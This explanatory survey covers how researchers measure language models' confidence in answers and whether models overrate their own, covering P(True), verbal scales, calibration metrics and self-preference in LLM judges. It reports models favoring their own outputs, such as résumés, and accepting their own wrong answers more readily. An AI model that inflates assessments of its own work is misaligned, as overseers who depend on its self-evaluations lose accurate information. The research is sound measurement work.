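# Do language models overrate the truth of their own answers?

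## How a model is asked whether an answer is true

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most people use one as a chatbot that answers questions, but it can also judge a proposed answer, reporting whether the answer is correct and how probable that is. If these reports are reliable, a system can use them to decide when to decline to answer, consult a stronger model or send a case to a human reviewer. Very often the model is judging an answer it produced itself, and a growing body of research examines whether models are too lenient with their own answers. The results depend a good deal on how researchers put the question to the model.

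### Producing an answer and judging it true

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, the network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, a program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In an example from Keeling and Street (2024), *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the question "Who directed Fight Club?" may yield first "David" and then "Fincher". Multiplying together the probability each token had when it was drawn gives the probability that the model produces that exact answer.

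The probability that a model will produce a particular answer is a poor guide to how probable it is that the answer is true. Suppose that a model, asked for the first president of the United States, would write "George Washington" with probability 0.5, "Washington" with 0.3 and "It was George Washington" with 0.1. All three answers make the same claim, and their combined probability is 0.9. Dividing that probability among different wordings doesn't make it less probable that Washington was the first president. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them.

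Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer can reverse a model's choice. Given "USA" and "Canada" as options for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 puts more probability on "USA". If the first option is instead written "U.S. of A.", a rare string, "Canada" gets more probability. Questions with several right answers cause a related problem. One test question from Lin and colleagues asks for any prime number below 208. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 46 right answers would give each about 2%, although each is certainly correct.

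One fix is to sample many answers and group them by meaning. If 95 out of 100 answers name Fincher, the model's confidence in that answer is about 95%. This method works for answers the model tends to give. It is of little use for an answer the model would never write, because that answer scores zero whether or not the model would accept it if shown it. Comparing how a model treats its own answers with how it treats other people's therefore requires a question that can be asked about any answer.

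### P(True)

The standard way to ask a model whether an answer is true comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers first found that large models give well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But a model can do well on such questions by comparing the options, without deciding whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, so they turned to asking about one answer at a time.

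Researchers first ask the model a plain question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", and sample an answer. They then write a new prompt that repeats the question, gives the sampled answer under the label "Proposed Answer", asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the next token. Researchers can read it directly from the model's next-token distribution without generating more text.

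The wording of the answer now has less effect on the calculation, because "Washington" and "George Washington" each get their own P(True). Both values can be close to 1, and so can the values for all 46 primes.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried the format on answers that people had written for existing tests, pairing each right answer with a random wrong one. On these, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. They then applied the format to the models' own answers in trivia, arithmetic, word problems, sentence completion and programming. This was harder, partly because models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. It helped to place worked examples of the true-or-false task before the question, and to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

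The procedure has changed little since then. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, requests the log-probabilities of the twenty most likely next tokens, and converts the one for "A" into a probability. For example, a log-probability of −0.22 becomes a P(True) of about 0.80.

### Percentages, verbal scales and comparisons

Reading P(True) directly requires token probabilities, which the companies behind commercial models often do not provide. The alternative is to have the model state its confidence. Lin and colleagues were the first to obtain calibrated statements, by training GPT-3 on arithmetic problems to follow each answer with a figure such as "61%" or a phrase such as "medium confidence". A year later Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got usable percentages from chatbots without extra training.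 They asked for the probability either together with the answer or in a second round.

On a verbal scale, the model chooses a phrase instead of giving a number, and the researcher then converts the phrase to a number. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use seven steps from "very low" to "very high" and space them evenly from 0 to 1. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range. Tian and colleagues took their values either from a survey of 123 people or from how often answers with a given phrase had been right. The conversion can distort a phrase's meaning. On the seven-step scale, for example, "very high" counts as complete certainty, which few people would mean by it.

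Stated confidence also depends on how the request is phrased. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the numerical range, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the verbal format, while keeping the question and answer the same. The stability score of stated confidence was 0.913 under these changes, compared with 0.986 when only the prompt used to get the answer varied.

All these methods judge one answer at a time. The other common format is a choice between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed language models as a cheap substitute for human raters and described both formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Comparison picks up small differences that separate scores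 can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When pairs of very similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

Another limit of comparison is that it shows which answer a judge prefers but not how likely the judge thinks either answer is to be true. A judge that prefers answer X to answer Y may give both a low probability of being right, or both a high one.

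### Calibration and its measures

A judge is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers summarize miscalibration with several measures that can give conflicting results.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the judgments into bins by confidence. In each bin one takes the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

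ECE = Σ (size of bin ÷ total) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

If a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to 50 answers, 35 of which are right, and 0.6 to another 50, 30 of which are right, the gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is 0.1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judgment of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% will average 0.1875.

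AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Scores assigned at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

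Tian and colleagues point out that a judge who guesses on true-or-false questions and reports 50% confidence each time has a perfect ECE, even though its scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a judge that gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though it is very overconfident about its errors. If a model inflated all its self-judgments uniformly, an AUROC computed only on its own answers would therefore not change. ECE also doesn't show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident. To measure this, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, subtract the share of right answers from the average stated confidence, so a judge that averages 0.9 on answers of which 70% are right has a gap of +0.2.

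In their benchmark, fifteen commercial models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated a percentage confidence with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar clustering in models without special training, and found that their stated confidences distinguish correct answers from errors less well than their token probabilities do.

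Studies disagree about which way of asking gives the best-calibrated answers. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, Tian and colleagues found an ECE of 0.164 for P(True) and 0.068 for a percentage given together with the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite order for the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters: 0.233 for P(True), 0.513 for a percentage and 0.441 for the verbal scale. The designs differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues had to estimate P(True) from repeated samples, and they scored only the answer that the model had given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the token probabilities directly and asked about all four options of every question. Three in four of the answers they asked about were therefore wrong, which penalizes any method that often gives high figures. Studies also differ in whether their bins have equal widths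 or equal numbers of judgments. Because of these differences, an ECE from one paper is seldom comparable with an ECE from another.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and chat turns

Most of the models that Kadavath and colleagues studied were base models, which are trained only to predict text. Chatbots are instruction-tuned, which means that developers train them further to follow requests and give responses that human raters prefer. Training on prediction alone rewards calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a base model that was regularly 70% confident and 60% right could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and training tends to find such simple improvements. They tested this on the meanings of answers, using the grouping method described above.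 Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

Training on human preferences concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward, which makes the model's probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this in their own preference-trained model by flattening all its probability distributions by the same fixed amount, but they warned that such an adjustment might not be enough after heavier training.

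Instruction-tuned models also receive their input in a special layout, the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured its effect separately from that of instruction tuning. They tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Instruction tuning raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Adding the chat template raised the ECE by another 0.027.

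A model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. The template uses special markers to divide this string into turns and label the author of each as the user, the assistant (the model itself) or the system, which supplies standing instructions. The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, but the roles are much the same. The same answer, word for word, can therefore appear in the model's own turn, with the user asking afterwards how confident the model is in it, or in the user's turn, as part of the material to be judged.

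In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues noted that language models typically have no explicit way of knowing whether they or someone else wrote a given token. This is no longer true of many current models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the internal representations in 25 models with downloadable weights. In 13 of them, the representation of the assistant message was distinct from the other two. Seven could also identify it when asked who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere. These models recognize the label on the message. Whoever assembles the transcript controls that label and can put it on text the model did not write.

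### Whether authorship should matter

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is debatable whether language models literally have credences, but P(True) has the right form to be one because it assigns a number to the claim that a given answer is correct. A credence should not depend on who stated the proposition. For example, the claim that Washington was the first president is the same proposition whether it appears in the assistant's turn or the user's.

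The one exception is that authorship can be evidence of whether an answer is true. If one model gets 90% of trivia questions right and another gets 60%, a judge that cannot check an answer has good reason to trust the first model's answers more, even if the judge is the first model. But authorship is weaker evidence the more the judge can work out about the answer directly, and a 90% record does not justify giving one's own answers a 99% probability of being true. Does a model give "true" a higher probability when the answer is its own, and if so, is the increase larger than its record can justify?

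## What counts as inflation and how to measure it

Researchers who report inflated self-judgments are not all measuring the same thing. Four quantities are common, and a model can score high on one and zero on another:

1. Overconfidence is the model's average P(True) on its own answers minus the share of those answers that are right.
2. The acceptance difference is the rate at which a judge accepts its own answers minus the rate at which it accepts other models' answers. Its counterpart in pairwise comparison is how often the judge picks its own answer.
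3. The own-error gap makes the same subtraction for wrong answers only. It is the judge's false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it calls correct) on its own errors minus the rate on other models' errors.
4. The framing effect is the change in the judgment when an identical answer appears in the model's own turn instead of the user's.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. In the same conversation, a user then asks whether each answer is correct. The model accepts 66 of its 70 right answers and 21 of its 30 wrong ones.

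### Overconfidence

This model accepts 87 answers although only 70 are right, so it is overconfident by 17 points. For a judge that only says yes or no, the share of accepted answers takes the place of the average P(True). The 17 points are the 21 wrong answers it accepts minus the 4 right answers it rejects. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, divides this difference by the number of judgments to measure whether a judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. This measure can hide many errors, since a judge that accepted 21 wrong answers and rejected 21 right ones would score zero.

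Yes-or-no verdicts are also cruder than probabilities. Suppose a model gives every answer a P(True) of 0.7, and 70% of the answers are right, so its average probability matches its accuracy. If a program counts anything above 0.5 as acceptance, the model accepts every answer, including all the wrong ones, and its false acceptance rate is 100%. A high false acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show that the underlying probabilities are too high.

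An overconfident model's confidence scores can still separate its right answers from its wrong ones, since calibration and AUROC measure different things. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time. Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident by 8 points. But a user who discarded every answer below 80% confidence would be left with only right answers from Model B, while Model A's identical scores would give the user no way to identify the tenth of its answers that are wrong.

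Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that a model that is better at a task also has more information to base its confidence on, so when two models are compared, a higher AUROC may reflect only a better grasp of the task. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology. It is the skill at the task that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual skill shows how much of the available information the ratings use. Meta-d′ requires a task with two possible responses, which open-ended questions don't have. Cacioli instead calculates what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right goes away once the model's confidence in it is known.

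### Lenient and strict judges

A judge can be overconfident about its own answers without treating them differently from anyone else's. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them and whatever the question. If it answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it accepts 63 of its right answers and 18 of its wrong ones. It therefore accepts 81 answers when only 70 are right, which makes it overconfident by 11 points. Its own-error gap is still zero, because its false acceptance rate is 60% for everyone's errors.

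Suppose the same judge assesses a weaker model that got 50 of the 100 questions right, and accepts 45 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. It overrates the weaker model by 25 points, more than twice as much as it overrated itself. It still accepts its own answers more often, at 81% compared with 75%. This acceptance difference of 6 points is entirely because more of its own answers are right.

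A strict judge can have the opposite profile. If it accepts 61 of its 70 right answers and 9 of its 30 wrong ones, it accepts 70 in total, which equals the number that are right, so it is not overconfident overall. But if it accepts only 10% of other models' errors, compared with 30% of its own, it has an own-error gap of 20 points.

### When the judge's answers are better

The acceptance difference is therefore not evidence of bias unless the comparison accounts for the quality of the answers, and the same is true of win rates. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that eight of nine models clearly favored résumés they had generated over human-written ones, by margins from 26% to 98%. Those margins could also arise if the models wrote better résumés, so the study reports a second measure that takes quality into account.

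One way to measure inflation is to compare a model's judgments of its own answers with those of outside judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other models picked them 54.5% of the time. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers, even though it preferred them more than half the time. The proposed DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them, here −2.2 points. That difference is too small to mean much, because in a check on 100 questions with a different pair of models, the panel and human annotators gave win rates 3 points apart and chose the same answer only 74% of the time.

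Quality can also hide a bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, model a judge's score as a sum of several terms, of which the important ones are:

judge's score = leniency + β × reference score + γ (only if the answer is the judge's own)

The reference score comes from people, β measures how closely the judge's scores follow it, and γ is the self-bias. A further term covers favoritism toward models from the same developer's family. In the simulations, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. Suppose the judge's own answers have a quality of 0.3 and a competitor's have 0.6. The judge scores them 0.49 and 0.48, so it seems impartial. If the qualities are 0.8 and 0.4, the scores are 0.89 and 0.32, a difference of 0.57, which is more than twice the actual bias of 0.25.

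Some earlier studies compared a judge's scores for its own answers with human scores for the same answers. On this measure, a judge that scores every model generously looks biased toward itself. The regression's leniency term corrects for this by using the judge's scores for other models too. The regression still depends on good reference scores. If the judge's answers have merits that the human raters miss, the regression will count some of that merit as self-bias.

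*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures bias without a reference score by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The bias for each answer is the average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank from the answer's own model. If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places. A judge's leniency doesn't affect this measure, because every judge assigns the same eight places. It does affect a companion measure that uses scores from 0 to 5, where a judge that scored every answer generously would seem to favor its own. Even the ranking measure shows only that a judge disagrees with the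 others about its own answers, and in principle that judge could be right.

Another approach is to compare only answers of the same standing, such as those that human raters preferred. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measures how much more often the judge agrees with the raters when they preferred its own answer than when they preferred someone else's. Where answers can be checked, correctness can replace human preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues use questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer is right. They measure harmful self-preference by how often the judge picks its own answer when the other one is right.

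They also report a "legitimate" ratio, which is how often the judge's own answer is right when the judge picks it. This ratio is easy to misread because a judge that always picks itself can still score high. If its answer is right in 90% of the pairs, its legitimate ratio is 90%, but its harmful self-preference is 100% because it also picks its own answer every time that answer is wrong.

### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

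Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that splits a judge's bias in pairwise comparisons into two kinds of mistake. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Let LSP, for legitimate self-preference, be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those pairs, and let ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, be the same average for the pairs in which its answer is worse. The judge's overall preference for itself is then

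SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

A perfect judge would vote for itself exactly as often as it deserved to, so the bias is SP − Acc. Rearranging gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first product measures the votes the judge gives to its own worse answers, and the second measures the votes it withholds from its own better ones.

Suppose the judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge votes for its own answer with an average probability of 0.9 in those pairs and 0.5 in the other 40. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and its unrecognized merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so its bias is 0.14. If the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.3, both products would be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still vote for its own worse answers with an average probability of 0.3. The same arithmetic applies to the model that accepted 87 of its 100 answers.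 Its unearned credit is 0.21 and its unrecognized merit is 0.04, and the difference is its 17 points of overconfidence.

Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP because the two mistakes can offset each other. But a judge can give itself unearned credit without preferring its own answers. For example, a judge that tosses a coin for every pair has an ILSP of 0.5. If its answers are better in 30% of pairs, its unearned credit is 0.35, its unrecognized merit is 0.15 and its bias is +0.20. If its answers are better in 70% of pairs, its bias is −0.20.

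A judge that got a question wrong may have little idea which of two answers to it is better, so it may pick its own by chance. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's losing answer with another model's answer that lost to the same competitor on the same question, and ask the judge again. If the judge votes for its own losing answers with probability 0.50 and for the replacements with probability 0.45, only the difference of 0.05 can be attributed to authorship. In reruns of four earlier studies, this control removed about nine-tenths of the measured self-preference on average.

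### Splitting the own-error gap

Tests in which the judge sees one answer at a time need a similar control. In the invented example, suppose a second model answers the same 100 questions and also gets 70 right. The first model, acting as judge, accepts 63 of the second model's right answers and 9 of its 30 wrong ones, for a total of 72. It accepted 87 of its own answers, so the acceptance difference is 15 points. Quality can't explain this difference because the two models are equally accurate. Wrong answers account for 12 of the 15 points. The judge accepts 70% of its own wrong answers and 30% of the other model's, which is an own-error gap of 40 points.

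Two further measurements show where the 40 points come from. First, the researcher presents the judge's own 30 errors again, this time in a user turn, and the judge accepts 18. Second, the researcher picks out the second model's 12 errors on questions that the judge also got wrong, and the judge accepts 6.

| Wrong answers | False acceptance rate | Drop from the row above | Source of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
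| Judge's own, in its own turn | 70% | | |
| Judge's own, in a user turn | 60% | 10 points | Framing |
| Other model's, on questions the judge failed | 50% | 10 points | Own content |
| Other model's, on all questions | 30% | 20 points | Question difficulty |

Half of the gap comes from question difficulty. The judge's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while 18 of the second model's 30 errors are on questions the judge answered correctly. The judge accepts only 3 of those 18, because it usually has the right answer to compare them with. A judge that ignored authorship would show this part of the gap too.

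The 10 points for own content are the difference that remains after accounting for the turn and the question's difficulty. They may reflect the mistaken belief that produced the error, or wording that the judge finds familiar. Their size also depends on the control, because two models can fail the same question with different wrong answers, one more plausible than the other. In one variant, Roytburg and colleagues keep only replacements that reach the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning and wording differ. Comparing the two models on only the 12 questions that both failed would also be stricter, since the judge's other 18 errors may be on easier questions.

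Framing is the easiest part to isolate because the text stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues take the model's confidence in an answer placed in the assistant's turn and subtract its confidence in the same answer placed in the user's turn. They ask about all four options of every question, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn are ones the model would not have chosen. Their result therefore mainly estimates the effect of labeling an answer as the model's own, with little contribution from whether the model would have given that answer itself.

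### Odds ratios

Some studies report the own-error gap as an odds ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. At a false acceptance rate of 70% the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, and at 30% they are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is 2.33 ÷ 0.43, or about 5.4, even though the judge accepts its own errors only about 2.3 times as often (70% ÷ 30%).

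The same odds ratio can correspond to very different gaps. Rates of 95% and 78% also give about 5.4, although they are only 17 percentage points apart. Odds ratios also multiply across steps instead of adding as differences do. The three steps in the table have ratios of about 1.56, 1.5 and 2.33, whose product is about 5.4.

Jin and colleagues use odds ratios because they estimate the own-error gap with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing who had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments. The regression has terms for each judge's general leniency and for how easily each model's errors pass, plus a term for each judge that applies only to its own errors. For all six judges, this last term gave an odds ratio well above 1. Framing can't have contributed, since every judgment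 took place in a fresh context. In the invented example, the baseline for this comparison would be 60% instead of 70%, and the unadjusted odds ratio would be 3.5.

The regression also allows for differences in question difficulty, both in general and for a particular judge. This removes some of the difficulty effect but probably not all of it, because the estimate still relies partly on comparing questions the judge failed with questions it got right.

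Finally, the judge may favor its own answers whether they are right or wrong. In the invented example, it accepts 94% of its own right answers and 90% of the other model's, a gap of 4 points, compared with a gap of 40 points on wrong answers. Jin and colleagues test for this kind of difference between the gaps using a separate set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model.

### When framing and content interact

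Attributing 10 points to framing and 10 to the content being the judge's own assumes that the researcher first moves the judge's error to a user turn and then replaces it with another model's error. The order would not matter if the label had the same effect on every text. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, vary the label and the true author independently and find that the label has the largest effect when the model did produce the text.

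Suppose the judge in the example accepts 52% of the other model's errors on the questions it failed when they appear in its own turn, and 50% when they appear in a user turn. The label then adds only 2 points to the acceptance rate for the other model's errors, but 10 points for the judge's own. How the 20-point gap between 70% and 50% is divided therefore depends on which change is made first. Changing the turn first attributes 10 points to framing and 10 to own content, while changing the author first attributes 2 to framing and 18 to own content. Both calculations are correct, but readers of a study that reports only one can't see that the order affects the result. Reporting all four rates (70%, 60%, 52% and 50%) avoids this problem.

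## Why a chosen answer looks likelier to the model that chose it

A model overestimates the probability of some answers and underestimates that of others. It usually gives an answer it rates as probable, so it is more likely to choose an answer if it happens to overestimate that answer's probability. Because of this selection effect, its confidence in its own answers can exceed their accuracy even if it would judge the same text identically whoever wrote it.

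### An example with four options

In an invented example, a question has four possible answers, and over many questions of the same kind each option is true a quarter of the time. A model without errors would give each option a credence of 0.25. Another model's estimates contain random noise and come out at 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. On the next question, it assigns the same four numbers in a different order, unrelated to which option is true.

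If the model always answers with its top option, its credence in its answers is 0.40, but only 25% of them are right, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

If the model samples its answers in proportion to its estimates, it gives the top option 40% of the time, the second option 25% of the time, and so on. Its expected credence in its answer is then

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.285

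The accuracy is still 25%, so the overconfidence falls to 3.5 points.

Suppose a second model answers the same questions, and its choices are independent of the first model's noise. The first model's credence in those answers is the average of its four estimates, 0.25, which matches the answers' accuracy.

If the first model always gave its top option, it would look biased on several of the measures described earlier. Its credence in its own answers would be 15 points higher than its credence in the second model's, although the two models are equally accurate. If it accepted every answer with a credence above 0.30, it would accept all of its own wrong answers and only a quarter of the second model's. But whenever the second model gave the top-rated option, the first model would rate that answer at 0.40 too, so the framing effect would be zero. In the earlier breakdown of the own-error gap,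 selection would count as part of "own content".

The contrast is this sharp only because the second model's choices are independent of the noise. Two models trained on similar text may overrate the same answers, in which case each would also overrate the other's answers.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this problem from choices between projects or investments. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. In their simplest case, three alternatives are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

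The effect grows with the number of alternatives. With ten alternatives instead of three, the highest estimate would average about 1.54. This matters for open-ended questions, where a model may have many candidate answers.

The effect shrinks when the alternatives really differ in value, because errors in the estimates seldom change the choice when one alternative is far better than the rest. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern still held. By the same reasoning, selection should inflate a model's self-judgments most on questions where it has little idea of the answer, and least where one answer is clearly the most likely.

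The remedy is to discount the estimates before choosing. Smith and Winkler start from a prior distribution over the true values, treat the estimates as noisy evidence about them, and rank the alternatives by the resulting posterior means. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, each estimate moves toward the prior mean:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + s × (estimate − prior mean)

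Here s is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences rather than noise. In the four-option example, the prior mean is 0.25 and the estimates differ only because of noise, so s is 0 and the top estimate of 0.40 drops to 0.25. If half of the variation came from real differences, the formula would give 0.325.

### Why calibrated estimates escape the curse

An adjusted estimate of this kind is calibrated, and selection does no harm to a model whose estimates are calibrated for each option. Suppose that whenever the model's estimates are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the four options really are true 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. The credences are the same as before, but the accuracy now depends on how the model chooses:

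| How the answer is chosen | Average credence | Accuracy if the estimates are noise | Accuracy if the estimates are calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top option | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| In proportion to the estimates | 0.285 | 0.25 | 0.285 |
| Independently of the estimates | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A calibrated model gives its own answers a higher probability of being true than answers picked at random, but its own answers are right more often by the same amount.

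The calibration has to hold given all the estimates for a question. A check that pools every option from every question can miss the problem, as another invented example shows. Half of the questions are of type 1 and half are of type 2:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: estimate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Type 1: share true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2: estimate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
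| Type 2: share true | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the pooled data this model is perfectly calibrated. For example, options with an estimate of 0.40 are true 50% of the time in type 1 and 30% of the time in type 2, which averages 40%. But if the model always answers with option A, its average credence is 0.45 and its accuracy is 40%. An estimate of 0.40 is too high when it comes first and too low when it comes second. The model only answers with the option that comes first, so its answers include only the 0.40 estimates that are too high.

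Real measurements show a similar difference. Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration error on multiple-choice questions using only the top-rated option for each question, and noted that this gives a larger error than using every option. One possible reason is selection. Another is that many of the other options are plainly wrong, so a model can easily rate them near zero.

### Choosing and judging are separate steps

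The four-option example uses the same estimates to choose an answer and to judge it. But a language model chooses its answer through token probabilities, then gives it a P(True) in a second step. Selection inflates P(True) only to the extent that the two steps make the same errors.

Choosing an answer and judging it share some errors. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and then judge each answer. The answer the model was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions. If half of the 15-point excess in the example carried over from choosing to judging, P(True) would be 0.325 instead of 0.40. The next section covers how far models repeat their errors when they work through a question again.

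Selection should matter most when the judgment itself decides which answer to keep. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested such a procedure in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. The model writes four answers and judges each one separately, and the program keeps the highest-scoring answer and reports its score as the confidence. Compared with judging a single answer, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 65% to 72%. But the AUROC of the confidence scores fell from 0.71 to 0.65, and it also fell on general academic questions and medical exam questions. The procedure can select a wrong answer because its score happens to be high, which makes the reported scores less informative.

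The evidence is only suggestive, because the two procedures also used different judging prompts and because the AUROC of a much smaller model, Ministral-3-3B, rose slightly on all three tests. Kapikiran and colleagues also tried choosing the answer by direct comparison and then scoring it separately, so the score didn't affect the choice. This gave a higher AUROC than the first procedure in four of six cases.

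### Early results on self-evaluation

Early experiments with P(True) found that models had trouble judging their own answers, but not simply because they overrated them. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They expected a model's own samples to be harder to classify than answers written by people. The model already rates its samples as fairly plausible, so they may lie close to the boundary between what it would label true and what it would label false. The model might also be overconfident about its own samples.

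This difficulty showed in zero-shot tests, where the prompt held six worked judgments written by the researchers but no examples from the task itself. P(True) was poorly calibrated in these tests and lay close to 0.5 for typical samples. A judge that gives every answer about 0.5 overrates the answers on a task where 20% are right and underrates them on a task where 80% are right. The prompt may have pulled P(True) toward 0.5, since three of its six examples were true and three were false. On arithmetic, however, nearly all samples got a P(True) above 0.5. Even where P(True) was too high or too low overall, the largest model usually gave higher values to right answers than to wrong ones.

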